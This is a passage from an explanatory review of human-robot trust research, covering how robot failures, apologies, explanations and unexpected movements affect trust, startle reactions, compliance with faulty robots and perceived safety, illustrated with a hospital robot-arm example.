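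Lee and See use these terms for how well trust matches a machine's capabilities:

- **Calibration** is the match between trust and what the machine can do. If an arm completes 95 of 100 handovers, a nurse who expects about that many has calibrated trust. A nurse who expects it never to fail trusts it too much, and one who expects it to drop every other cup trusts it too little.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. In an example from Pagliarani and colleagues, a user with poor resolution trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects 60% or 90% of the time.
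- **Specificity** is whether trust follows the right function at the right moment. A user with poor functional specificity sees a robot grasp cups reliably and assumes it will also hand them over safely. A nurse with good temporal specificity trusts the arm less when low sun shines into its camera, and more again when the sun has gone.

Trust can be right on average and still have poor specificity. Suppose a robot arm succeeds 98% of the time with mugs and 66% of the time with glasses, and three-quarters of the cups on the ward are mugs. Its overall success rate is 90%. A nurse who expects 90% every time will trust the arm too little with mugs and far too much with glasses.

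People have run into problems both by trusting automation more than it deserved and by trusting it less. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

### Where trust starts

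People form a view of a robot before it has done anything. According to Pagliarani and colleagues, they read its appearance and manner quickly and largely automatically, and infer what it can do and how to treat it. Studies they cite found that cuteness makes robot faces seem more trustworthy, and that people who have seen more fictional robots expect more of real ones. In a study of care tasks, a single brief interaction with a soft gripper raised trust significantly.

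Makers of home robots lead with expressive faces, plush surfaces and carefully chosen demonstration videos, none of which show a patient how often an arm drops cups. Pagliarani and colleagues describe trust gained this way as "borrowed, not earned", and argue that high expectations make the disappointment sharper when faults appear. They recommend matching a robot's appearance to its abilities, and letting new users experience its limits in a structured first session before they use it unsupervised. In that session, the hospital arm might try and fail to pick up a glass.

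Trust that starts too low also causes problems. A patient who wrongly thinks the robot arm is clumsy will avoid it and so never see it work well. Overestimating the arm is more dangerous, though, because the patient may come into contact with it unexpectedly, whereas a patient who underestimates it mostly loses its help.

People also differ in how readily they trust machines, and those who trust more readily are not necessarily careless. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine, but say this needs more research.

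### A simple model of loss and recovery

A short formula shows how a failure might change trust. Let

T = S / (S + F),

where T is trust, S is the number of successes a person has seen, and F is the number of failures, each multiplied by a weight for how much it counts. A patient who has seen nine successes and one failure of weight 1 has a trust of 9/10, or 0.90. Then the arm spills hot tea, and the patient gives this failure a weight of 3. F rises from 1 to 4, and trust falls to 9/13, or 0.69. To bring it back to 0.90, the arm needs 36 successes to set against those 4, which means 27 more.

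A failure of weight w takes w × T/(1 − T) successes to make up, where T is the trust before the failure. With w = 3, that is 3 successes at a trust of 0.50, 27 at 0.90 and 297 at 0.99. The more people trusted the robot, the more successes it needs to regain their trust completely.

The formula can also represent trust based on appearance. Suppose another patient starts at 0.90 only because the arm looks friendly, and this impression counts as much as one handover, so S is 0.9 and F is 0.1. The same spill lowers this patient's trust to 0.9/4, or about 0.23.

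Counting failures more heavily than successes keeps trust below the true success rate in the long run. If a robot arm succeeds nine times out of ten and each failure counts three times as much as a success, trust settles at 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75 rather than 0.90.

This is an illustration. The weight of 3 is invented, and people don't keep a tally. The formula also assumes that old events count as much as recent ones, that nothing the robot says afterwards matters, and that a task completed in an odd way counts as a full success.

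Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured how trust changed from one event to the next. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot on mock construction tasks. Their average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 65.3 after they read a short description of the robot. It rose to 76.5 when the robot delivered foam bricks successfully and showed a happy face, and fell to 57.0 when the robot failed.

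Trust fell 19.5 points after the failure, having risen only 11.2 after the success. The formula reproduces all three scores with a failure weight of only about 1.1, if people started with the equivalent of 1.4 successes and 0.7 failures. High trust leaves little room for another success to raise it and plenty of room for a failure to lower it. Matching three scores by adjusting three quantities can't confirm the formula, but it does show that a steep fall in trust is not enough to prove that people count failures more heavily than successes.

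### Which failures cost most

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, compared kinds of failure in an online video experiment. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. The 326 participants watched a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. A hidden operator controlled the arm.

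Participants started with $10. Before each of three videos, they bet $2 either on the robot or on a coin toss, and lost the money if their choice failed. They also rated their confidence in each bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The score measures perceived reliability (how likely people think the robot is to succeed), which is narrower than trust.

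The first video differed between 11 groups of about 30 people each. Five groups saw the robot fail, five saw the same failures followed immediately by a success, and one saw a success with no failure. Everyone then watched two more successes. The table shows how much the average score changed after the first video.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
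| Reached for the bottle, froze for 15 seconds and withdrew | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

After a success with no failure, the score rose by 1.31. The standard errors were about 0.7 to 0.9, so small differences in the table mean little.

Trust fell most when the robot fumbled the bottle, and second most when it froze. It fell less when the robot chose the wrong object or the wrong place. The evidence that the five failures differ is weak, because the p-value rose from 0.034 to 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05, after a correction for running several tests. Putting the flask in the bin is also a doubtful example of a failure, since 42% of the people who saw it thought the robot had done its job. The researchers therefore added the stapler and the marker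 pen.

Some viewers seem to have given the robot credit for handling the wrong object well. One person who had watched it throw away the stapler believed in its abilities, but was "not so sure it will pick up the right item". That doubt was sensible, since some learned policies do go for the wrong object when the instruction changes, as the tests with soup and tomato sauce showed. A viewer who noticed only the smooth movement would trust the robot too much. On a ward, a robot that smoothly delivers another patient's medicine is more dangerous than one that fails to pick up the cup.

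Reliability scores recovered quickly, without any apology or explanation from the robot. When a success followed the failure in the same video, the results did not differ detectably from those for a success alone. Among people who had seen only the failure, two later successes brought the average above its starting level for every type of failure. By the end, 95% of all participants chose the robot over the coin with a confidence of at least 3, although this choice involved no money.

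Two successes are far fewer than the 27 in the example. One reason may be that the viewers had no history with the robot. Someone who starts with one success and one failure has a trust of 0.50. A new failure of weight 1 lowers it to 0.33, and two successes then raise it to 0.60. If the failure had a weight of 3, two successes would raise trust only to 0.43. The results suggest that viewers gave the failure a light weight or gave extra weight to what they saw last. No one has tested how quickly a patient who has watched the arm work for months would regain trust after a spill.

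At the end, people who had seen only a failure in the first video still scored the robot lower than everyone else, at 3.88 compared with 4.58. The failure may have had a lasting effect, but the other groups had also seen three successes instead of two, which could explain some of the gap.

### When failures repeat

A robot that fails once will probably fail again. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied repeated failures with people in the same room as the robot. Each of 54 participants solved six tangram puzzles, in which players fit flat shapes into an outline, together with a one-armed robot called TIAGo. The robot worked properly in the first puzzle and failed on purpose in the second, fourth and sixth. There were three kinds of failure:

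- it froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece;
- it put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged;
- it didn't close its gripper fully, and carried on as if it were holding a piece.

Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each failure once. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the robot might make minor errors.

After the first failure, average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of the robot's intelligence fell from 4.67 to 4.19 on a five-point scale. Later failures did not keep lowering the ratings, and both ended close to their levels after the first failure. In an earlier study that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite, Nesset and colleagues also found that the first failure hurt trust most. The first failure also lowers trust most in the formula. Three spills in a row, each with a weight of 3, would lower trust from 0.90 to 0.69,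 then 0.56, then 0.47.

A mixture of failures could reduce trust more than the same failure repeated, because it suggests that the whole robot is unreliable and makes the next problem harder to foresee. Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude that it does, but the difference in trust they found was small enough to be chance (p = 0.36). Mixed failures did lead to lower ratings of the robot's intelligence after the second failure, but this difference had disappeared by the third. Only six people saw each repeated failure, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust.

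The order of failures made some difference. People considered the misplaced piece and the missed grasp more severe than the freeze, and a failure lowered trust more when the one before it had been mild. The researchers suggest that a mild failure leaves people expecting a fairly dependable robot, so the next failure surprises them more. They single out a severe failure after a mild one as especially damaging, but their test of that combination was not statistically significant.

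Freezing was the least damaging failure here but the second most damaging in the betting experiment, probably because TIAGo placed its piece after the pause, while the arm in the video gave up. One participant thought TIAGo had just needed more time. Another said of the misplaced piece that "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". People who trust a robot too much may blame themselves for its mistakes, in which case the mistakes do not lower their trust.

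### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Designers often give robots faces, gestures and nods to make them easier to trust. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when such a robot behaves badly. *Science Robotics* published the experiment in July 2026, and Drexel University describes it in *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*.

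Fifty healthy men spent about two and a half hours each in a laboratory with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. For half the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh". For the other half, it spoke the same lines without moving. Each man chatted with Pepper and then made decisions with it, such as choosing which object would be most useful on a desert island. Pepper argued for a different choice, and the researchers recorded how often the man changed his mind.

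The first two interactions went smoothly. In the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical arguments. The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and by testing saliva for oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding. A sensor on the forehead tracked activity at the front of the brain.

Trust fell with both versions of Pepper, and the robot's influence on people's decisions dropped by more than half. When the expressive version made errors, activity rose in brain regions that people use to notice broken rules and to work out what others intend. Oxytocin also rose, and the men with more of it trusted the expressive robot less. The researchers interpret the oxytocin as a sign of wariness rather than affection.

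In an exploratory analysis, closer coordination between the two brain regions predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence. These associations appeared only with the expressive robot. They do not show that oxytocin caused the loss of trust, because the researchers measured the hormone but did not change it. The errors always came in the third interaction, after a long session, so tiredness or the passing of time could explain some of the changes. Topoglu and colleagues report that further analyses, which included a varied order, gave small but consistent support for the oxytocin pattern.

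The researchers conclude that expressive design can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust. They are more cautious in IMPO's article for general readers, *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, where they say that errors damaged trust and influence with both versions of the robot, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains processed the errors. All the participants were young men, and the study used only one robot design, according to the article.

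Pepper's errors were also conversational errors, and a patient may well feel personally slighted by a robot that interrupts. This experiment did not test whether the same patient would feel slighted by a friendly-looking arm that pauses in mid-air.

### Deviations without failure

In most of these experiments, the robot visibly failed at its task or in conversation. The hospital arm, by contrast, hesitated and then delivered the cup, which counts as a success under the simple formula.

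There are theoretical reasons to expect a deviation to reduce trust somewhat, even when the robot completes its task. In *Trust as Extended Control*, Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) describe trust as a person's confidence in predicting how a robot will behave, especially in response to their own actions. On this view, people lose confidence when their predictions go wrong more often than they expected. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly argue that jitter, abrupt replanning and strange recoveries violate expectations. Neither paper includes an experiment testing the idea.

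The evidence is thin and mixed. In the betting experiment, people who saw the arm freeze for 15 seconds and then succeed were no less willing to bet on it than people who saw it succeed immediately. But the bet was only about whether the bottle would reach the bin, so someone might bet on the arm and still refuse to put a hand next to it.

The tea-order study came closer to showing an effect on trust, because participants trusted the robot less when its arm took confusing routes. But the odd movement also made the shared task harder and continued through a whole round, so the study can't show how one unexplained pause would affect trust. In a navigation experiment that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite, coming too close to people lowered trust more than stopping abruptly or turning corners badly.

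People may also get used to odd behaviour. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe professional dancers who worked with an unpredictable robot and gradually came to trust it as they learned to anticipate its patterns. A deviation may therefore reduce trust only until people learn to expect it.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a brief hesitation or jerk, repeated over days, in a task that otherwise goes well. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same successful handovers, lasting the same time, but adding an unexplained pause to one in ten for only one group. They would need to record how soon people reach for the cup, how often they pull back, and how much they say they trust the arm.

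### Apologies, explanations, promises and corrections

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into performance (what a machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). An apology mainly signals good intentions, which is closest to purpose. An explanation concerns process, and a successful correction is evidence of performance. This suggests that each kind of repair restores a different part of trust.

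Naderi and colleagues' results for apologies fit this idea. After failing to deliver the bricks, their robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Average trust rose from 57.0 to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In another task, where the robot had to report how many bricks were left, an apology recovered 38%. Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered strongly, but ratings of its competence, which had fallen to the low 50s, returned only to the low 60s. People seem to have found the robot likeable again without being convinced that it could do the job.

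Every participant received the apology, so it is unclear how much trust would have returned without one. Repeated questions about trust may also have prompted some participants to give a higher score after the apology. An apology may not restore everyone's trust. In the delivery task, trust fell further after the apology among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, but five people are too few to generalise from.

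Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research in which specific explanations of a failure restored trust better than general admissions, and another study in which explanations worked better with an apology. Their own experiment compared three responses to a failure. The robot ignored it; said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix any problem; or named the failure, apologised and corrected the misplaced piece or missed grasp.

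When the robot ignored a misplaced piece or a missed grasp, people trusted it significantly less. One said, "I was very lost and unsure whether to help or not." Trust did not differ significantly between the vague admission and the full explanation and correction. Both included an apology, so the experiment can't separate the effect of apologising from that of admitting the problem. After a freeze, no response made a significant difference to trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues suspect that drawing attention to a pause may make it seem worse, but their data are inconclusive.

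Promises to do better are riskier. Tabatabaei and colleagues report that Karli and colleagues found such promises raised trust more than explanations did. But Nesset and colleagues found that when a robot made a promise and then failed again, trust fell further than if it had said nothing after the first failure. In the formula, the promise increased the weight of the next failure. Such a promise is rarely justified for a robot running a learned policy, given how inconsistent the low-cost arm was in repeated trials.

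A robot can repair trust through its actions, without words. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which a robot that corrected its own mistake regained more trust than one that waited for permission or did nothing. In an online study by a different group, people trusted a robot more when it attempted a repair, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing. In the betting experiment, too, a success straight after a failure cancelled most of the damage.

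A second attempt at picking up a bottle or a puzzle piece is harmless. But when a robot arm is handling hot tea over a patient's bed, it should ask for help before trying again, even if asking makes it look less competent. Some of Tabatabaei and colleagues' participants saw a request for help as a sign that the robot couldn't cope, but others saw it as cooperation.

### When repair makes trust less accurate

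Repairing trust is useful only if it brings trust closer to what the robot can do. Suppose a software update has lowered the arm's success rate from 0.90 to 0.70, and a spill lowers the patient's trust from 0.90 to 0.69. Trust is now only 0.01 below the success rate. If an apology raises it to 0.80, it will be 0.10 too high.

If the arm's success rate is still 0.90, the same apology helps, because it reduces the gap from 0.21 to 0.10. But the apology sounds the same in both cases, so the patient can't use it to tell which one applies. In Naderi and colleagues' delivery task, trust rose by 8.6 points although the robot had only changed its facial expression and spoken, neither of which made the next delivery more likely to succeed. A design team that judges apologies by how much trust they recover will therefore favour the most persuasive ones, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault.

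An explanation can do better if it tells people when the robot is likely to fail, though it has to be true. If the arm that succeeds with 98% of mugs and 66% of glasses drops a glass and says it has trouble seeing transparent objects, the nurse can trust it less with glasses and just as much with mugs. The nurse's average trust might not rise, but it would become more specific.

People can also come to trust a robot too much after many routine handovers. Each uneventful handover adds to their trust, even while the gripper is slowly wearing out. Pagliarani and colleagues consider this overtrust the most important case and say single-session studies can't detect it.

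A hospital could check its trust-repair methods by asking patients, before and after an apology, how many of the next ten handovers they expect to succeed. If their estimate rises from seven to nine but the robot arm still completes only seven, the apology has made them overconfident.

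## How unexpected behaviour puts people at risk

A patient made overconfident by a robot arm's apology may reach for a cup before the arm has stopped moving, while one who has lost confidence may wave the arm away and miss the medicine it was bringing. People can also be harmed by an involuntary reaction, such as flinching when the arm lurches, and being afraid of a robot every day may itself be harmful. Almost all the evidence on these dangers comes from laboratory studies in which nobody was hurt.

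### Startle

If the arm jerks as it crosses the bed, the patient may react before thinking, for example by raising a hand and hitting the gripper or knocking the cup. Kirschner and colleagues counted such reactions in the quiz experiment from the first section.

While each person answered questions on a tablet, the arm traced squares on the far side of the table. After a random number of squares, it moved straight towards the person and stopped at one of six distances, from 25 centimetres in front of the tablet to the tablet's edge. In one set of approaches it always moved at 0.25 metres per second, a common safety limit for teaching a robot a movement by hand. In the other it moved at 0.55 to 1 metre per second. The fastest of these approaches also came closest, so the effects of speed and distance can't be separated in this set.

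Two people then checked the videos for signs of startle, such as jerking shoulders, a frozen posture or a head pulled away, and of surprise, such as raised eyebrows. They agreed well, scoring 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Participants reacted most to the arm's first approach, which they had not expected. The researchers left this approach out of their model because they wanted to describe people who know that the arm may come closer. That is a reasonable choice for an assembly line, but the model doesn't cover a patient who sees the arm do something odd for the first time.

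From the remaining approaches, they derived a speed cap meant to keep reactions to 15% of approaches or fewer. The caps they used follow a straight line,

v = 0.03 + 1.5d,

where v is the highest permitted speed in metres per second and d is the distance in metres. The cap applies within 30 centimetres, and the robot obeys whichever is lower, this cap or a separate limit based on collision injuries. Eleven new people then worked beside the capped robot.

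| Distance | Speed cap (m/s) | Approaches with a reaction, first coder | Approaches with a reaction, second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 | 25% | 50% |

Kirschner and colleagues count this as a success at five of the six distances, but by the first coder's figures it succeeded at only four. At the closest distance, about four centimetres from the fingertips, between a quarter and a half of approaches caused a reaction, although the arm moved at only three centimetres per second. Slowing down was not enough to prevent these reactions once the arm was almost touching the person, and an arm that hands over cups has to come at least that close.

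The experiment covers only some of the steps between a surprise and an injury. Suppose a hospital's robot arm makes 10,000 handovers a year and does something unexpected in 100 of them. If patients react to 15% of those surprises, there will be 15 reactions. If one reaction in ten spills the tea or brings a hand into the arm's path, there will be one or two accidents a year. Only the 15% relates to Kirschner and colleagues' experiment, and the other figures are invented. The one-in-ten figure matters most, because many of the reactions they counted were harmless. Raising an eyebrow or pulling away does not bring a person into the robot's path. *To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017) describes shifts of gaze and laughter as typical reactions to unexpected robot behaviour.

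Sudden movements can also lead to contact in a crowd. In *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) imagine a humanoid robot in an airport that politely touches the shoulder of someone blocking its way. The person spins round and knocks the robot off balance. The robot throws out its arms to steady itself, hits a passer-by and topples towards a motorised wheelchair, which jerks out of the way and rolls over an elderly person's foot. In another example, a robot stops abruptly to avoid one pedestrian, and the people walking behind run into it.

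These examples are scenarios rather than reported accidents. Salvini and colleagues also cite crash tests in which mobile robots weighing 80 to 200 kilograms hit child-sized dummies at up to 1.66 metres per second. The probability of injury was low, which is somewhat reassuring about direct collisions. But a dummy does not spin round when a robot touches its shoulder, so such tests can't measure how often a startled person would fall or hurt someone else.

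### Ignored warnings

Some robots protect people mainly by warning them about hazards. A robot that notices the oven is on may let the user switch it off, because designers of care robots often want to help people do things for themselves. Menon and Holthaus, in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, point out that this protection depends on the user's cooperation. If the user ignores the robot, the oven stays on, however good the robot's sensors are.

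Menon and Holthaus argue that cooperation depends partly on "social credibility", their term for how well a robot follows the social norms of the place where it works. A robot loses credibility if it interrupts at bad moments, repeats itself, comes too close or follows someone into the bathroom. The user may then switch it off, which ends all its reminders, or leave it on and stop listening. They also suggest that a user who gets an unusual alarm might try to make the robot behave normally again instead of checking the oven, just as airline pilots have been known to try to debug automation that does something unexpected.

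Menon and Holthaus present an argument but no data. Menon's *An Experiment Demonstrating the Link between Social Credibility and Safety* describes a preliminary test with 30 people. They solved Sudoku puzzles in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a home fitted out for experiments, while a robot interrupted them four times. It warned them once about the oven, twice about power sockets, and once about another robot overheating in a different room. The oven and the sockets really were on.

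For half the participants, the robot kept a suitable distance, approached from the front, faced them and spoke politely. For the others, it passed too close, interrupted from behind, looked at the floor and spoke abruptly. The table shows how many people responded to three of the warnings.

| Warning | Polite robot | Rude robot |
|---|---|---|
| Oven left on | 79% | 50% |
| Sockets still on (second warning) | 71% | 31% |
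| Other robot overheating | 79% | 56% |

People who had the rude robot also rated the hazards as less dangerous. Between 15% and 20% of them went to look and then did nothing. Those who did deal with a hazard took longer on average and checked the surroundings more thoroughly first, perhaps because they doubted what the robot had told them.

If these rates held in ordinary homes, a robot's politeness would matter more than a small improvement in its sensors. For every 100 ovens left on, a robot that noticed 99 would get people to respond about 78 times if it was polite and about 50 times if it was rude. Perfect sensors would add at most one more response.

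The study is too small to establish the rates. Menon did not expect statistically significant differences between the questionnaires and reports the results as trends. The percentages fit groups of 14 and 16 better than the stated 15 and 15. If the groups were 14 and 16, ten people responded to the second socket warning in one group and five in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The rude robot broke several norms at once, so the study can't show which one mattered. It also didn't test whether people would switch a robot off, or whether they would stop listening after months of correct but tiresome reminders.

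Menon and Holthaus propose that a robot should preserve its credibility for emergencies. When its credibility is low, it would postpone routine interruptions, such as offering a drink, or show a message on its screen instead of speaking. It would still interrupt loudly for a fire. Deciding what counts as routine is difficult, because an offer of water can be a courtesy to one patient and a medical precaution for another. The robot also needs a way to estimate its credibility before the user stops listening.

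### Following a faulty robot

People may also do what a robot tells them after they have seen it make mistakes. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested this in the same Robot House. Each of the 40 participants, aged 19 to 60, arrived to have lunch with a friend but met the friend's robot instead, because the friend was supposedly running late. The robot worked correctly for some participants, but for the others it sometimes moved in the wrong direction and carried out a choice they had not made.

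The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it gave them. Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness did depend on the task, for example on whether they could undo its effects.

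Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, later analysed the reasons people gave. Twenty-six of the 40 described something like being on autopilot. One "thought it was odd but did not question the decision, followed instructions". Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned being in an experiment, but more may have acted for that reason, because the researchers did not ask about it directly. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, so they may have been trusting the university rather than the robot.

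People may follow a robot in an emergency even after seeing it perform badly. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide people through a building and then set off a fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

The result is striking, but only about 13 people had seen the robot fail. Even if a fifth of all people who had seen it fail would refuse to follow it, a group of 13 would still have no refusals about 5% of the time. TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* puts the total at 42 volunteers, mostly students, which leaves 16 for all the exploratory versions that followed. In one of these, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come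 in. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers found that people refused to follow only when the robot made mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it.

Robinette and colleagues suggested explanations other than excessive trust. Participants may have known they were not in danger, or they may have followed the robot to be polite or to complete the experiment. Wagner, one of the researchers, later argued in the 2021 review *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that nobody can assume laboratory findings will hold in a real emergency, when people are tense, confused and inattentive. The review also describes another group's simulated evacuation, in which only about 12% of people followed the robot's guidance. How readily people follow a robot evidently varies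 a great deal with the setting.

Serena Booth found similar evidence outside the laboratory when she had a robot ask people to let it into a student dormitory. Robohub reports that people on their own let it in 19% of the time, while groups did so in 71% of trials. The robot had not malfunctioned, so the study does not repeat the earlier experiments, but it shows that many people can refuse a robot's request when no researcher seems to be in charge.

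People have relied too much on automation in documented accidents, such as the grounding of the Royal Majesty, but that ship was not a robot giving instructions. Salem and colleagues compare their results with drivers who follow satellite navigation too closely, and cite a newspaper figure of 300,000 British car accidents connected with such devices. That figure is weak evidence about robots because it comes from a newspaper and concerns a different machine. Better evidence would be hard to get by experiment, because an ethics board is unlikely to approve a study in which following a faulty robot is truly dangerous.

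### When ratings and conduct diverge

Salem's participants rated the faulty robot poorly but still did as it asked. In *Dominance and Movement Cues of Robot Motion*, Reinhardt, Pereira and colleagues found a milder mismatch between people's ratings and their behaviour. Twenty-five people assembled cardboard sandwiches while a robot arm worked in the same space. In one version, the arm backed off and stopped whenever a collision was possible, while in another it kept going. People trusted the yielding arm more, rating it 3.31 out of 5 on average compared with 2.63, but they took about a minute to finish the task in both versions.

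One reason people may keep following a robot they say they trust less is that a rating can fall gradually, while an action is often a choice between two options. Suppose a visitor lost in a hospital thinks a guide robot is right 90% of the time and their own guess would be right 60% of the time. After seeing the robot make a mistake, the visitor lowers the first estimate to 69%. A questionnaire would record a large loss of trust, but the visitor would still sensibly follow the robot. Their behaviour would change only if their estimate for the robot fell below 60%.

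The need for advice can't fully explain why people follow a robot's requests, because they already know not to throw away a friend's unopened letters. Their behaviour also depends on factors that trust questionnaires don't measure, such as who seems to be in charge, how awkward it would be to refuse and whether they are thinking about the request at all. Answering a questionnaire makes people stop and judge the robot, which they won't have done if they were acting automatically. Flinching is also involuntary, so a patient who reports complete trust in a robotic arm may still jump when it jerks.

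People also disagree about the same movement. Some of Reinhardt's participants liked the arm to wait for them, while others found this irritating. One said, "I found it best when the robot completely ignored me", because this made its next move easier to guess. Average predictability ratings were almost the same for all four versions of the robot's movement, so a designer who looked only at the averages would have missed these differences.

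Patients can be harmed by trusting a robot too little or too much. Salem and colleagues give the example of medication reminders, which a person may ignore because they doubt the robot, or obey when a fault makes the robot repeat them. Suppose a robot gives 1,000 reminders, of which 990 are correct and 10 repeat a dose already taken. A patient who ignores them all misses 990 doses, while one who obeys them all takes 10 double doses. Which is worse depends on the drug. An average trust score in the middle of the scale does not mean that patients are safe, because a patient who obeys half the reminders at random misses about 495 doses and still takes about five double ones.

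The patient needs a way to tell the ten bad reminders from the others. A pillbox with a compartment for each dose would help, because an empty compartment shows that the patient has already taken the pill. But a patient who has had hundreds of correct reminders may stop looking at the box, and one with dementia may not be able to use it. In those cases the check has to work without the patient, for instance through a dispenser that will not release the same dose twice.

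### Fear and strain

A robot can distress someone without touching them. In *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) give the example of a person working near a robot that swings a sharp tool at high speed. Even if the control system reliably prevents injury, the person may be under constant stress. The paper links perceived safety to six factors: the context of use, comfort, familiarity, trust, a sense of control, and the predictability and transparency of the robot's actions.

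An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers tested several of these. Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, had 27 people aged 20 to 37 play a quiz with Pepper, the humanoid robot from the oxytocin study. After a normal round, Pepper behaved badly in four different ways, each for three or four minutes:

- **Criticism:** it belittled every answer, including correct ones.
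- **Unpredictable behaviour:** it announced an error and went to sleep, then woke after 30 seconds and drove up to the person with an alarming sound. It opened and closed its hands and carried on with the quiz as if nothing had happened. Later it turned its head for no reason.
- **Pressure:** it came within about 60 centimetres and demanded an answer every second and a half.
- **Failure:** it stopped responding to speech and marked correct answers as wrong.

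After each round, participants filled in questionnaires. The table gives the average scores, and a higher score is better in every row.

| | Normal | Criticism | Unpredictable | Pressure | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 3.34 | 3.54 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| Comfort (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.99 | 4.55 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Sense of control (1 to 8) | 5.30 | 4.25 | 5.10 | 2.82 | 3.98 |
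| Trust (0 to 100) | 85.6 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 43.0 |

People felt significantly less safe when the robot Pepper pressed them for answers or stopped working properly. Its unpredictable behaviour did not significantly lower perceived safety, comfort or sense of control, which counts against the idea that any surprise makes people feel unsafe. Trust did fall, from 85.6 to 74.0. The researchers found this drop significant, although they conclude elsewhere that the unpredictable behaviour did not affect the ratings.

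Akalin and colleagues think people tolerated the unexpected behaviour because it was brief and did not stop the quiz. Surprise can also be entertaining. Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, note that unpredictable behaviour can make people feel engaged and apprehensive at the same time. Little was at stake in the quiz, and an experimenter was in the next room. Several participants said that knowing someone could step in made them comfortable. A patient alone at night with a robot arm holding hot tea has less reason to enjoy a strange movement. With only 27 people, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

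In the failure round, many participants couldn't tell whether Pepper had broken down, was still processing their answer or had trouble with their English. One pressed a sensor wristband seven times, hoping to fix the robot, although the band wasn't connected to it. This resembles the debugging that Menon and Holthaus worry about, though this participant had no oven to switch off. People may mind unexplained behaviour most when it blocks something they are trying to do.

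Across the five rounds, perceived safety correlated with comfort (0.78), sense of control (0.72) and trust (0.67). These correlations partly reflect overlap in the questions, because the eight items that measured perceived safety included ratings from "uncomfortable" to "comfortable", from "lack in control" to "in control" and from "unreliable" to "reliable". Someone who felt out of control would therefore score lower on safety. The correlations also don't show which feeling caused which. The researchers varied predictability but didn't measure it with a separate questionnaire, so there is no matching correlation for it.

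Participants who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings, felt less safe and less in control. Women felt less safe on average than men. The participants were 10 men and 17 women, most of them students, so the results are not evidence about how frail or elderly patients would feel.

These results do not demonstrate lasting psychological harm. Pepper lowered participants' ratings for a few minutes, and most said afterwards that they had enjoyed themselves. Studies would need to follow people at home or on a ward to find out whether months of living with an unpredictable robot would cause anxiety, poor sleep or illness. Some people would probably be more exposed than these volunteers. One participant said she felt trapped when Pepper came close because she had to stay seated and could not move away, and a patient confined to bed is in that position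 all day.

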